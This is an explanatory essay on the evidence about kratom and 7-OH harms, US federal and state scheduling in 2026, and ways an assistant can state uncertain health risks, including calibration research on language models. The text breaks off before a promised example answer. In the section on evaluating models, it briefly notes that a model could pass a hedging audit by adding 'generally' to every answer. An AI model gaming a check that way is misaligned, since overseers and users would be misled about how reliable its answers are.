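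The FDA study was far too small to prove that kratom is safe, though supporters often cite it as proof. When researchers see no cases of a harm among *n* people, the highest rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3/*n*, or 7.5 per cent for 40 people. The real limit is higher, because some volunteers took placebo and only a few took the largest dose. A study of this size can rule out that 12 grams of leaf regularly makes people collapse, but it would almost certainly miss a liver injury that affects one user in a thousand. It also can't detect dependence, because volunteers took only a single dose.

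Only one placebo-controlled study has tested whether kratom relieves pain. In *Kratom and Pain Tolerance* (Vicknasingam et al., 2020), 26 Malaysian men who used kratom regularly held a hand in ice-cold water. An hour after a kratom drink they lasted 24.9 seconds on average, up from 11.2 seconds before it, while placebo made no real difference. So kratom probably relieves pain for a few hours. But all the men were habitual users, some of whom may have recognised the drink, and pain from ice water is a poor model of back pain.

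A less obvious danger of kratom is that it can interact with other medicines. In another dosing study, Tanna and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers a small serving of kratom tea with two test medicines. The tea more than doubled the body's exposure to dextromethorphan, a cough suppressant, and raised exposure to the sedative midazolam by about 40 per cent. Kratom had slowed the enzymes that clear these drugs, and many antidepressants and heart medicines depend on the same enzymes. This finding is much firmer than most claims about kratom, and an assistant can act on it by asking which medicines a user takes.

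Garcia-Romeu and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,798 kratom users in the United States. Ninety-one per cent took it for pain, and 41 per cent had used it for opioid withdrawal. Of those who had used it for withdrawal, 35 per cent said they had gone more than a year without heroin or prescription opioids. About a fifth of all respondents reported adverse effects, mostly mild and brief.

That survey could not include people who had died, and people who stopped taking kratom because it made them ill were less likely to answer it. The respondents also had a reason to present kratom favourably, since the DEA had tried to ban it in 2016. The survey shows that some people believe kratom keeps them off stronger opioids. Only a randomised trial could show how often they are right, and no results from such a trial have been reported.

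### Poison centres, deaths and liver injury

Poison centres recorded 258 reports of kratom exposure in 2015 and 3,434 in 2025, according to a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report cited in a DEA order. The order also gives a survey estimate of 1.9 million kratom users in 2022. If that number was unchanged in 2025, there were about 18 reports per 10,000 users that year. This rate is only a rough guide, because surveys may miss users and not everyone who falls ill calls a poison centre.

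The trend is hard to interpret. More people may have taken kratom or heard of it, and callers who had taken 7-OH may have said "kratom" because that was the word on the packet. Counts for 7-OH alone are newer and have risen steeply. *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* (Diaz, 2026) gives 593 exposures for all of 2025 and 901 for the first half of 2026. The rise is consistent with the pharmacology, but sales were growing and publicity was heavy, so it doesn't show that a given tablet became more dangerous.

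Death records need even more care, because most people who die with kratom in their blood have also taken something else. The CDC examined 27,338 overdose deaths in 27 states between July 2016 and December 2017. Tests found kratom in 152 of them, and medical examiners or coroners listed it as a cause in 91. Kratom was the only substance detected in just seven of those 91, and the CDC could not rule out others. Fentanyl was listed as a cause in about two-thirds of the 152.

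Kratom may have contributed to more deaths than the seven that could be attributed to it alone. A drug can contribute to a death without being enough to cause it on its own, and many laboratories did not test for mitragynine, so some deaths would have gone uncounted. The records also predate 7-OH tablets.

For the newer compounds, the DEA relies on a programme that tests samples from overdose cases. The programme found MGPI in at least 56 cases between February 2025 and May 2026, 48 of them fatal, and MGM-15 in 17 cases between February and April 2026, 16 of them fatal. An assistant would be badly wrong to present the MGPI figures as an 86 per cent death rate, because hospitals and medical examiners choose which samples to send, fatal cases are more likely to be among them, and the order does not list which other drugs these people had taken.

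Liver injury from kratom is rare but well documented. The Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network, a group of American hospitals whose specialists judge whether a drug caused each case, attributed 11 cases to kratom in a 2021 report. Patients typically became ill within weeks of starting, with jaundice, itching or dark urine, and recovered after they stopped. Because the specialists had excluded other causes, these cases are good evidence that kratom can injure the liver. We can't tell from them how often it does, since nobody knows how many people took kratom without trouble or fell ill without reaching a participating hospital.

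Dependence is the best-established harm of regular use. Singh and colleagues surveyed 293 regular users in Malaysia in 2014. More than half scored as severely dependent on a standard questionnaire, and nearly all the rest as moderately dependent. Many drank several glasses of kratom a day, so the result does not apply to someone who takes it twice a month. For most people, withdrawal from the leaf seems unpleasant rather than dangerous, with aches, poor sleep and irritability.

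The evidence on concentrated products is mostly case reports. The DEA describes a 34-year-old man who moved from leaf powder to 7-OH tablets and then to MGPI, until he was taking nine 20-milligram doses a day and waking at night for some of them. When he stopped, he scored 31 on a clinical scale of opioid withdrawal, which is severe, and needed three to four days of treatment. One case can't show how often this happens, but pharmacologists would have predicted it.

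The evidence supports moderate confidence that kratom leaf causes dependence in heavy daily users and occasionally injures the liver. Certainty is low about almost everything else, including how often leaf alone kills. Any figures for 7-OH are even less certain. Animal studies, the potency of 7-OH and a growing number of uncontrolled reports all suggest that it is more dangerous than leaf.

### US policy from 2016 to 2025

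The federal government first tried to ban both main compounds, mitragynine and 7-OH. On 31 August 2016 the DEA gave notice that it would temporarily place them in US Schedule I "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Because every kratom leaf contains mitragynine, this would have banned the leaf as well. Users and members of Congress objected, and six weeks later the agency withdrew the plan and asked for public comments in its *Withdrawal of Notice of Intent to Temporarily Place Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine* (2016).

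In 2017 HHS recommended a permanent Schedule I listing for both compounds, but it withdrew the recommendation the following year. The assistant secretary for health, Brett Giroir, wrote to the DEA that the evidence was too weak and that a ban could itself do harm. Users might switch to deadlier opioids, people in severe pain might lose relief, patients might hide their use from doctors, and research would become harder. In terms of the decision threshold, Giroir raised the estimated harm of a needless ban and lowered the estimated probability of serious harm from the compounds.

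Citeline's *US HHS Pulled Recommendation To Make Kratom A Controlled Substance* reported that the reversal stayed private until HHS released the letter to two members of Congress, Mark Pocan and Morgan Griffith. Meanwhile, the FDA kept warning the public about kratom, and people who read only those warnings would not have known that HHS had withdrawn its support for a ban.

By July 2025, when the FDA recommended scheduling certain 7-OH products, the government was treating concentrated 7-OH separately from kratom leaf. That December, before the DEA had acted, the Justice Department announced the seizure of about 73,000 units of 7-OH products from three warehouses around Kansas City. The seizure was based on food and drug law, under which the FDA had already warned the two firms involved. 7-OH was not yet a controlled substance, so a customer with a packet at home was in a very different legal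 position from the warehouse owner.

### The notices and orders of 2026

The DEA announced two notices on 1 July 2026. One covered 7-OH above a threshold. Leaf would be illegal if 7-OH made up more than 0.05 per cent of its dry weight (0.5 milligrams per gram). A processed product, such as an extract or a pressed pill, would be illegal above the same percentage or if one item contained more than 1 milligram of 7-OH. The other notice covered MGPI, MGM-15 and MGM-16, with no threshold. HHS took comments on the 7-OH threshold until 10 September.

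The DEA acted faster on the second notice, placing the three related compounds in US Schedule I for two years on 26 August. Some of the order's evidence is solid, such as a survey of 51 MGPI products sold online, of which 39 were chewable tablets, 35 had appealing flavours and 71 per cent also contained 7-OH. Other parts are weak. The DEA treats sellers' warnings about lethal respiratory depression as confirmation that the products are as toxic as scheduled opioids, but a company may print a warning because its lawyer advised it to. MGM-16 was not on the consumer market, but the DEA included it because a vendor had listed it for future sale and a ban on MGM-15 alone would have left an obvious substitute.

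The DEA had described MGPI as a laboratory-made substance, but HHS later found evidence that some leaf products may contain traces of it. Because the August order set no threshold, even a trace would have made those products illegal. The American Kratom Association, which represents leaf sellers and users, sued that month to keep the order from applying to them. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that the order targeted "deliberately manufactured and concentrated opioid products", and Ericson reported in *Feds schedule Kratom derivatives as opioids* that the government was signalling to lobbyists that it would not enforce the ban against some leaf products. Such a statement may reassure a shop, but it does not exempt the shop's products from the order.

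In October the DEA issued two revised notices, which it lists under 14 October. It moved MGPI into the same notice as 7-OH and gave both compounds a shared threshold, on advice from HHS. MGM-15 and MGM-16 still had no threshold.

The DEA filed the resulting orders on 4 December, and HHS (2026) and the Justice Department announced them jointly. The order on 7-OH and MGPI runs for two years from 9 December 2026 and may be extended by a year. EconoTimes notes that the announcement included no promise of a grace period for possession.

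The temporary procedure explains some of the oddities in these orders. The DEA had to consider only three of the eight factors required for a permanent listing: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. The Congressional Research Service notes that the procedure allows only Schedule I, and that courts cannot review the result as they can a permanent listing. Fentanyl is in US Schedule II because doctors use it. An assistant should therefore never infer from the schedules that 7-OH is more dangerous than fentanyl.

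### How the December tests apply to real products

Let *M* be the milligrams of mitragynine per gram of a solid product, and *T* the combined milligrams of 7-OH and MGPI per gram. Under its concentration test and its ratio test, the order bans the product if

*T* > 1 or *M*/*T* < 100

The same tests apply to liquids, but the first uses milligrams per millilitre, according to *DEA sets temporary Schedule I controls for concentrated 7-OH products* (2026).

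A leaf powder with 15 milligrams of mitragynine and 0.1 milligrams of 7-OH per gram, and no MGPI, has a *T* of 0.1, well below 1, and an *M*/*T* of 150, so the order doesn't cover it. A half-gram tablet with 15 milligrams of 7-OH and no mitragynine has a *T* of 30 and an *M*/*T* of zero, so it meets both tests. The tablet would also have been illegal under the July proposal, and the leaf powder would have been legal.

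The ratio test stops manufacturers from avoiding the concentration limit by diluting their products. A maker could put 4 milligrams of 7-OH into a 5-gram gummy, for a concentration of only 0.8 milligrams per gram, but the gummy would also need 400 milligrams of mitragynine to reach a ratio of 100. The concentration test bans some products that pass the ratio test. An extract with 300 milligrams of mitragynine and 2 milligrams of 7-OH per gram has a leaf-like ratio of 150, but it is banned because *T* is 2. If the maker removed most of the 7-OH, the federal ban would no longer cover the extract, even though it would be nothing like traditional leaf and would contain 20 times as much mitragynine per gram as the powder.

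For some natural kratom leaf, the December tests may be stricter than the July proposal. The DEA says that natural 7-OH generally makes up less than 2 per cent of kratom's alkaloids, the family of compounds that includes mitragynine. Even if all the other alkaloids in a batch with 2 per cent 7-OH were mitragynine, the ratio of mitragynine to 7-OH would be 49 (98 divided by 2), and the batch would fail. A batch can pass only if 7-OH is below about 1 per cent of the alkaloids, and the limit is lower still when mitragynine makes up only two-thirds of them, as it often does. Chemists have also found that 7-OH forms as leaf dries and ages, so a powder's ratio could drop in storage.

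Officials may well leave leaf sellers alone, but "leaf is federally legal" is safe to say only about leaf with a laboratory result that passes both tests. The Justice Department has added that falling below the thresholds does not make a product safe, lawful or FDA-approved.

To justify the order, the DEA cites 169 reports to the FDA's adverse-event monitoring from 2023 through October 2026, according to EconoTimes. Reporters classified 154 of them as serious, and 21 involved deaths. The figures do not establish that 7-OH caused all 21 deaths, since anyone can file a report and people may have taken several drugs. Nor do they mean that 12 per cent of users who have a bad reaction die, because few people report mild reactions. The reports also can't give a rate of harm without the number of people who took 7-OH. They are a reasonable basis for suspicion and, together with the pharmacology,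 perhaps for precaution.

### Other countries and the US states

In October 2021, the WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence considered whether there was enough evidence on kratom, mitragynine and 7-OH to justify a critical review, the full assessment that precedes any recommendation for international control. It decided there was not, although one member disagreed about mitragynine and 7-OH, and kept all three under surveillance. The committee noted that almost all deaths linked to kratom also involved other substances and that serious toxicity was probably rare relative to the number of users.

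The WHO committee found insufficient evidence to move kratom to the next step of its review. Kratom's defenders often overstate this by saying that the WHO cleared kratom. The committee reached its conclusion before concentrated 7-OH became a mass-market product, so it is still useful for leaf but out of date for 7-OH tablets.

Countries that grow kratom have gone in opposite directions.

| Place | Position on kratom leaf |
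| --- | --- |
| Thailand | Legal since August 2021; a 2022 law bans sales to under-18s and to pregnant or breastfeeding women |
| Malaysia | Illegal under the Poisons Act 1952, with possible fines and prison |
| United Kingdom | Illegal to sell or import for its psychoactive effect since 2016; simple possession is generally not an offence |
| Australia | In Schedule 9 of the national Poisons Standard, for prohibited substances |
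| United States (federal) | Not scheduled, but the FDA says nobody may lawfully sell it as a drug, supplement or food additive |

Toxicology can't explain the legal differences in this table. Thai and Malaysian villagers have chewed the same leaf for generations, and much of the best research on regular users comes from Malaysia, where kratom is illegal. Thailand banned kratom in the 1940s and later lifted the ban, partly because prosecuting villagers for a customary habit was expensive and achieved little. The British law covers almost any psychoactive substance that it does not specifically exempt. Parliament therefore never had to judge kratom itself, and an assistant shouldn't cite the UK ban as evidence that kratom is dangerous.

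American states disagree just as sharply. Kansas placed 7-OH and kratom in its Schedule I on 1 July 2026, the same day the DEA announced that it would exempt the leaf. *DEA files intent to temporarily move 7-OH, 3 related substances* (Weakley, 2026) reports that officials urged residents to take their kratom to drug drop-off sites. Lists of state bans compiled before July omit Kansas, which may be why published lists conflict. A Kansas resident who read only the federal announcement that day could have concluded that the leaf was legal, when possessing it had just become a state crime.

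New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 23 November that limits sales from 21 February 2027 and sets a cap per serving, according to *DEA sets temporary Schedule I controls for concentrated 7-OH products*. The federal limit is per gram, so a product can comply with one limit and break the other.

### The cases for and against the ban

The agencies argue that 7-OH acts like a classic opioid, that companies sell it in sweet flavours beside the till, and that more people would die while regulators waited for good data. In July HHS (2026) and the FDA commended the DEA for acting against "enhanced" products. Their view of the pharmacology is sound. But these agencies also had an interest in defending a policy they had already announced, and officials' talk of "gas station heroin" elsewhere has gone well beyond what the human data support. The early draft of the policy also had real faults,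 which outsiders helped to find.

The companies are split by what they sell. The American Kratom Association (2026) supported scheduling 7-OH and stressed that the action did not target natural leaf. Another group, SABER (2026), praised the notices as "science-based", and the Global Kratom Coalition welcomed the December orders. All three may be right about the science, but leaf sellers gain when the government removes a stronger competitor and the scandal that came with it. Their statements are therefore better evidence that 7-OH is bad for the leaf business than that leaf is safe.

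The Holistic Alternative Recovery Trust, which represents the 7-OH industry, has argued that 7-OH products help people stay off more dangerous opioids and that leaf companies want to eliminate a rival. The trust also has a commercial interest, and it has no clinical trial to support its claim about opioids. According to EconoTimes, the FDA found no approved or investigational drug application for 7-OH above the threshold, so no company had an application open to test it as a medicine in American patients.

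The Consumer Choice Center's *DOJ and FDA shutdown 7-OH industry overnight* (2025) objected that the Kansas City seizures took place while the FDA's scheduling recommendation was still pending at the DEA. The centre takes money from several consumer industries, but its claim about the timing is correct and easy to check. It is a weaker argument against the seizures themselves, because the government relied on food and drug law, which does not require a substance to be scheduled first.

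Physicians and officials who support stricter state laws argue the opposite, that sparing the leaf is a mistake. One comment on the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's proposed rule for mitragynine-related compounds cited the board's own analysis, which describes breathing problems that naloxone reversed, patients who needed addiction medicines, and a growing number of Ohio deaths in which kratom alkaloids were a listed cause. But "kratom alkaloids" covers both mitragynine and 7-OH, so unless the toxicology reports separate them, we can't tell from these deaths whether leaf or tablets were responsible.

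Giroir's old question, what people will take instead, is still the most important one for the new ban. The order will probably prevent deaths if most 7-OH users move to leaf or into treatment, but it could cause some if many move to street opioids, which often contain fentanyl. Nobody has measured this. Researchers could begin in 2027 by comparing overdoses and treatment admissions in Kansas, where users have also lost the leaf, with those in neighbouring states where it is still sold.

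## How to state a contested risk

Nobody knows how often kratom leaf injures the liver, but an assistant still has to answer people who ask. To answer usefully, it should name one outcome and estimate how many people suffer it, out of a stated number who took the substance over a stated period. It should then say how certain the evidence is and what finding would change the estimate.

"Cannabis is linked to psychosis" leaves out how large the risk is and why it is uncertain. A fuller version might be: "If 1 in 100 people would develop a psychotic disorder during their lives without cannabis, the figure for daily users may be nearer 4 in 100. People prone to psychosis may also be more likely to use cannabis, so the effect of cannabis could be smaller than this difference. Studies that assess people before they start using cannabis would help to settle how much it adds to the risk."

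Leaving out the size of a risk can frighten people by accident. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the WHO, put processed meat in Group 1, its class for things that cause cancer in humans. Tobacco smoking is in Group 1 too. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), the public was alarmed largely because the announcement didn't make clear that the class reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the chance.

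When nobody has measured how often a harm happens, the assistant should say so and then say what the evidence does support. The evidence may show only that the harm happens, or that it can't be more common than some limit.

### How reviewers grade certainty

Most reviewers of medical evidence rate certainty with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate each outcome separately, so one set of trials can give high certainty about nausea and very low certainty about liver failure. The meanings below follow the definitions in the review *Patient education interventions for the management of inflammatory bowel disease*. The wordings are suggestions for an assistant.

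| Certainty | What it means | Possible wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "It causes..." |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | "It probably causes..." |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "It may cause..., but the studies are weak" |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | "Nobody has good evidence on whether..." |

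Evidence from randomised trials starts at a high grade and evidence from observational studies at a low one, as *Effects of Exercise-Based Pulmonary Rehabilitation in Patients with Long COVID* explains. Reviewers then adjust the grade. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons to lower it: flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), too few people or events (imprecision), conflicting results (inconsistency), studies of a different population, dose or product from the one in question (indirectness), and signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished (publication bias).

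There are three reasons to raise the certainty rating of evidence: the effect is very large, larger doses produce larger effects, or the remaining differences between the groups would have hidden the effect. For example, if kratom users in a study were younger and drank less than non-users but still had more liver disease, age and drinking couldn't explain the result.

Evidence from the Malaysian ice-water experiment on kratom and pain starts at high certainty because the experiment was a randomised trial. It drops one level for imprecision, because the trial was small, and another for indirectness, because the trial tested habitual users and pain from ice water. That leaves low certainty that kratom relieves the pain most people take it for.

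The evidence on cannabis and psychosis starts with a grade of low because it is observational. But the association is strong in daily users, and stronger when the cannabis is potent. A large effect that grows with the dose justifies a higher grade, though doubts about inherited risk lower it again. Moderate seems fair, but another careful reviewer might say low, so an assistant should explain the grade it gives.

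### No serious events among 40 people

Let *r* be the true chance that a substance seriously harms someone who takes it. The probability that none of *n* people come to harm is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm, set that probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

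*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 40 volunteers in the FDA's pilot study had taken kratom, the rule would give a limit of 3/40, or 7.5 per cent, and the exact equation would give 7.2 per cent.

This limit is not an estimate of how many people kratom harms. Researchers would need to study about 3,000 people without finding a case to lower the limit to 1 in 1,000.

### Reports without a denominator

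Adverse-event reports have the opposite problem, because they count cases but not users. To turn the 21 reported deaths involving 7-OH into a death rate, an assistant would need the number of users (*N*), the share of deaths that somebody reported (*f*) and the share of the reported deaths that 7-OH caused (*c*):

rate = 21 × *c* / (*f* × *N*)

None of these is known. If 2 million people took 7-OH, the reports included every death, and 7-OH caused half of them, the rate would be about 0.5 deaths per 100,000 users. If only 200,000 people took it, the reports included one death in ten, and 7-OH caused all of the reported deaths, the rate would be 105 per 100,000. These inputs are invented, but neither set is absurd, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of 200.

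"The FDA has received 21 reports of deaths involving 7-OH, and nobody knows how many people have taken it" is accurate and still worrying.

### Three agencies and one set of studies

The FDA is part of HHS, and the DEA relies on both for medical advice. If all three warn about a substance, a user may wrongly count the warnings as three independent confirmations of the danger.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a substance causes a particular harm, or odds of 1 to 4. A study then finds something that is four times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. Three independent studies with that result would multiply the original odds by 64, giving 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If three agencies each issue a warning based on the same single study, the probability should stay near 50 per cent.

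In practice agencies add a little, because their staff may catch mistakes or hold unpublished data. If each agency's estimate has an error of similar size, and the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then the average of *n* estimates is as good as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Three agencies whose errors correlate at 0.9 are worth 3/2.8, or about 1.07. At 0.3 they are worth nearly two.

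Reassurances from different agencies can also be based on the same evidence. HHS withdrew its recommendation to ban kratom in 2018, and the WHO committee declined a full review in 2021. Both had few studies to look at and must have looked at many of the same ones, so kratom's defenders shouldn't count the two decisions as independent findings. An assistant can often check for overlap by comparing the studies the agencies cite, and then write, "Three agencies warn about this, mostly on the basis of the same case reports."

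### Calibration and how to score it

An assistant's own confidence should also match how often it is right. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) checks the calibration of five models using a common measure, the expected calibration error. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

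Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It claims 90 per cent confidence on 50 of them and gets 40 right, which is 80 per cent. On the other 50 it claims 60 per cent confidence and gets 30 right, which is 60 per cent. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

A scoring rule grades each answer separately. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is *q*, its expected score is

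*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term doesn't depend on what the assistant says, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. So the assistant gets its best expected score by stating its true confidence. In the example, its average score is 0.205. If it had claimed 80 per cent instead of 90 on the first 50 questions, the average would have been 0.200.

Calibration alone isn't enough, though. A second assistant that claimed 70 per cent confidence on all 100 questions, and got the same 70 right, would have a calibration error of zero. But its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the overconfident assistant's, because it never tells the user which answers are more reliable. An assistant that adds the same caveat to every claim about kratom has this fault.

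Both measures need questions with known answers. Nobody can yet grade an assistant's statement about the effects of ten years of kratom use, so researchers test models on exam questions and hope that the results carry over to questions like this one.

### How people react to uncertainty

Experts have often feared that people stop trusting those who admit uncertainty. The best-known test of this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first of five experiments, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

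Across the four online experiments, the sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate drop, while the range reduced it by only 0.15. The range made almost no difference to trust in the people who produced the number. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. Those who saw a range trusted the rate about as much as those who saw the figure alone.

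*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. The vague sentence also slightly lowered trust in the source, but the range did not.

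In these experiments, the verbal version also left out how uncertain the figure was, so they don't show that digits are better than words. Reading that a number could be "higher or lower" tells someone very little. A single cautious word isn't enough either. When van der Bles and colleagues wrote "an estimated 116,000", readers thought the figure was no less certain than when "estimated" was left out.

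In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a number, and readers barely changed their view of how uncertain the number was. An assistant should therefore say outright when a range is wide. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* also describes focus groups on breast screening in which a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust.

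For kratom there is often no range to give, because the doubt is about the quality of the studies. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States that tested ways to state uncertainty by asking people whether they would wear glasses to protect themselves from COVID-19. GRADE wording, plain-language wording and a margin of error each made people less willing to wear the glasses. That is a sensible reaction to weak evidence of a benefit. But if people react the same way to weak evidence of a harm, they will take fewer precautions, which matters a great deal with a drug.

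Prior beliefs may also affect how people react to uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. However, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that people's reactions depended on whether the evidence fitted what they already believed (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*). A daily kratom user and a worried parent may therefore react differently to the same caveat.

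### Conflicting advice and false balance

An assistant should not describe a gap in knowledge as a dispute among experts. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) review studies of how audiences respond to each. They conclude that audiences often react badly to expert conflict, while admitting the limits of a study usually does little damage and sometimes increases trust. For example, hardly anyone has studied long-term kratom use, so an assistant should say that instead of "Experts disagree about long-term kratom use."

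The harm from conflicting advice may also spread to other topics. Medical Xpress' *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces receptivity* (2021) describes an experiment led by Rebekah Nagler of the University of Minnesota, in which people who had seen conflicting health information were more resistant to advertisements for other, widely recommended behaviours. The effect seemed to come mainly from a general backlash against health advice and research. However, Jesch (2023) notes in *Cascade of confusion* that although observational studies support the effect, it does not hold consistently.

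One possible remedy is to explain first how science works. Nagler, Gollust and colleagues (2023), in *Sustaining positive perceptions of science*, showed 1,604 American adults conflicting health information. Those who first read a message about the process of scientific discovery had more positive attitudes to science. An assistant might achieve a similar effect with a clause such as "the WHO reviewed this before the concentrated tablets were common", though nobody has tested that.

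False balance can mislead even people who have been told where most experts stand. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told 402 people what share of a panel of economists agreed with certain statements. There was a consensus on half of the statements, such as one about a carbon tax, with which 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed. The panel was divided on the rest. Some participants also read one comment from each side, with a clear explanation of how the comments were chosen.

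Participants who read the paired comments perceived less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists accepted. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. They could see the percentages throughout, so giving the full count doesn't cancel the effect of quoting both sides. The effects were modest in Koehler's related studies of film reviews, and neither topic has the stakes of a health decision.

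A plain statement of the consensus may help more than a table. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising the broad agreement among experts reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers. An assistant that mentions a minority view should therefore first say where most of the evidence lies. It can leave out a minority view that doesn't affect what the user should do.

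### How well language models express uncertainty

Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence score with each answer. GPT-5 got 82 to 84 per cent right and was slightly underconfident. The others did worse, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were consistently overconfident. Adding a warning that some clinical details might be missing hardly changed which answers the models chose.

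The researchers then replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information." Some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. This test is more relevant to kratom, where the right answer is often that nobody knows.

A model can also have the right number and choose the wrong words for it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models simulated predictions, such as the chance that a drug would cause a severe allergic reaction. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases often didn't rise and fall with the numbers. They did much worse on certainty than on likelihood. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 was among the nine, but most were small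 open models, so the average result is weak evidence about the best assistants of late 2026.

Patients' questions, unlike exam questions, are usually short and leave out important details. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians judge 888 chatbot answers to such questions. They found problems in 21.6 per cent of answers from the best chatbot and 43.2 per cent from the worst. The study tested models from 2024 and measured quality and safety, not calibration.

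OpenAI's health test, HealthBench, uses realistic conversations and marking criteria written by physicians. One of its themes is responding under uncertainty. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant explains uncertainty better than earlier models and that physicians rated its answers above those written by other physicians. The rate of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71 per cent in two months. These are improvements, but the announcement includes no calibration figures, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

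Newer tests assess the wording itself. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 to an answer that only tells the user to consult a doctor, 3 to one that names the source of the uncertainty, and 4 to one whose confidence fits the evidence. An audit method in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) flags a model if more than a third of its answers on contested topics contain no hedging words. This check is easy to run and would catch an assistant that states disputed claims as fact. But a model could pass by adding "generally" to every answer, a word readers hardly notice.

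Training can make overconfidence worse. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a broad multiple-choice test after its initial training, but much less so after the later training that made it a helpful assistant. One likely reason is that people prefer answers that sound sure. Another is that tests that only mark answers right or wrong give no credit for admitting doubt, whereas the Brier score would penalise false confidence.

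Users can also lead a model into error. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, added false opinions to medical exam questions. Eight models made more mistakes when told that other physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer than when told that it "might not be" correct. GPT-4o was the most easily swayed. The study measured accuracy, not stated confidence, and companies have since replaced these models. Still, a user with jaundice who writes "my doctor has already ruled out kratom as the cause" is applying the same kind of pressure, and the assistant should not dismiss kratom as a possible cause on that basis.

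### Whether hedged answers are any use

Critics of hedging argue that a person deciding whether to swallow something needs a yes or a no and can't use a long list of caveats. They also say that "the evidence is limited" may sound like "it's probably fine". The trials in Norway and the United States partly support this worry, since people who read about uncertainty were less willing to protect themselves.

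An assistant can be unsure how common a harm is and still be firm about what to do. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. The decision threshold is the chance of injury above which stopping the substance is the better choice. If missing a real liver injury would be 99 times as bad as stopping kratom for a few days without need, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. A kratom user with yellow eyes has a chance of liver injury well above that, so "Stop taking it and see a doctor today" needs no caveat, even though nobody knows how common liver injury is among kratom users.

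A cautious recommendation may protect trust. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a Canadian experiment in which experts disagreed about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. Participants trusted the government slightly more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

False certainty can reduce trust later. In an online trial about COVID-19 vaccines, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, gave people either a certain or an uncertain announcement about a vaccine's effectiveness, then told them that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard the uncertain version. Many kratom users know people who have taken it for years without obvious trouble. If an assistant tells them that kratom always seriously damages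 the liver, they have good reason to ignore what it says next.

The critics are right to object to answers that contain only caveats. An assistant should give its advice first, then mention only the uncertainty that could change what the person does.

### Two answers about long-term use of kratom leaf

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take kratom leaf every day for years. A vague answer might be:

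> Research on kratom is mixed, and experts disagree about its safety. It's a good idea to talk to your doctor before taking any supplement.

Each sentence is defensible, but the user learns nothing about what could happen to them. A better answer would be:

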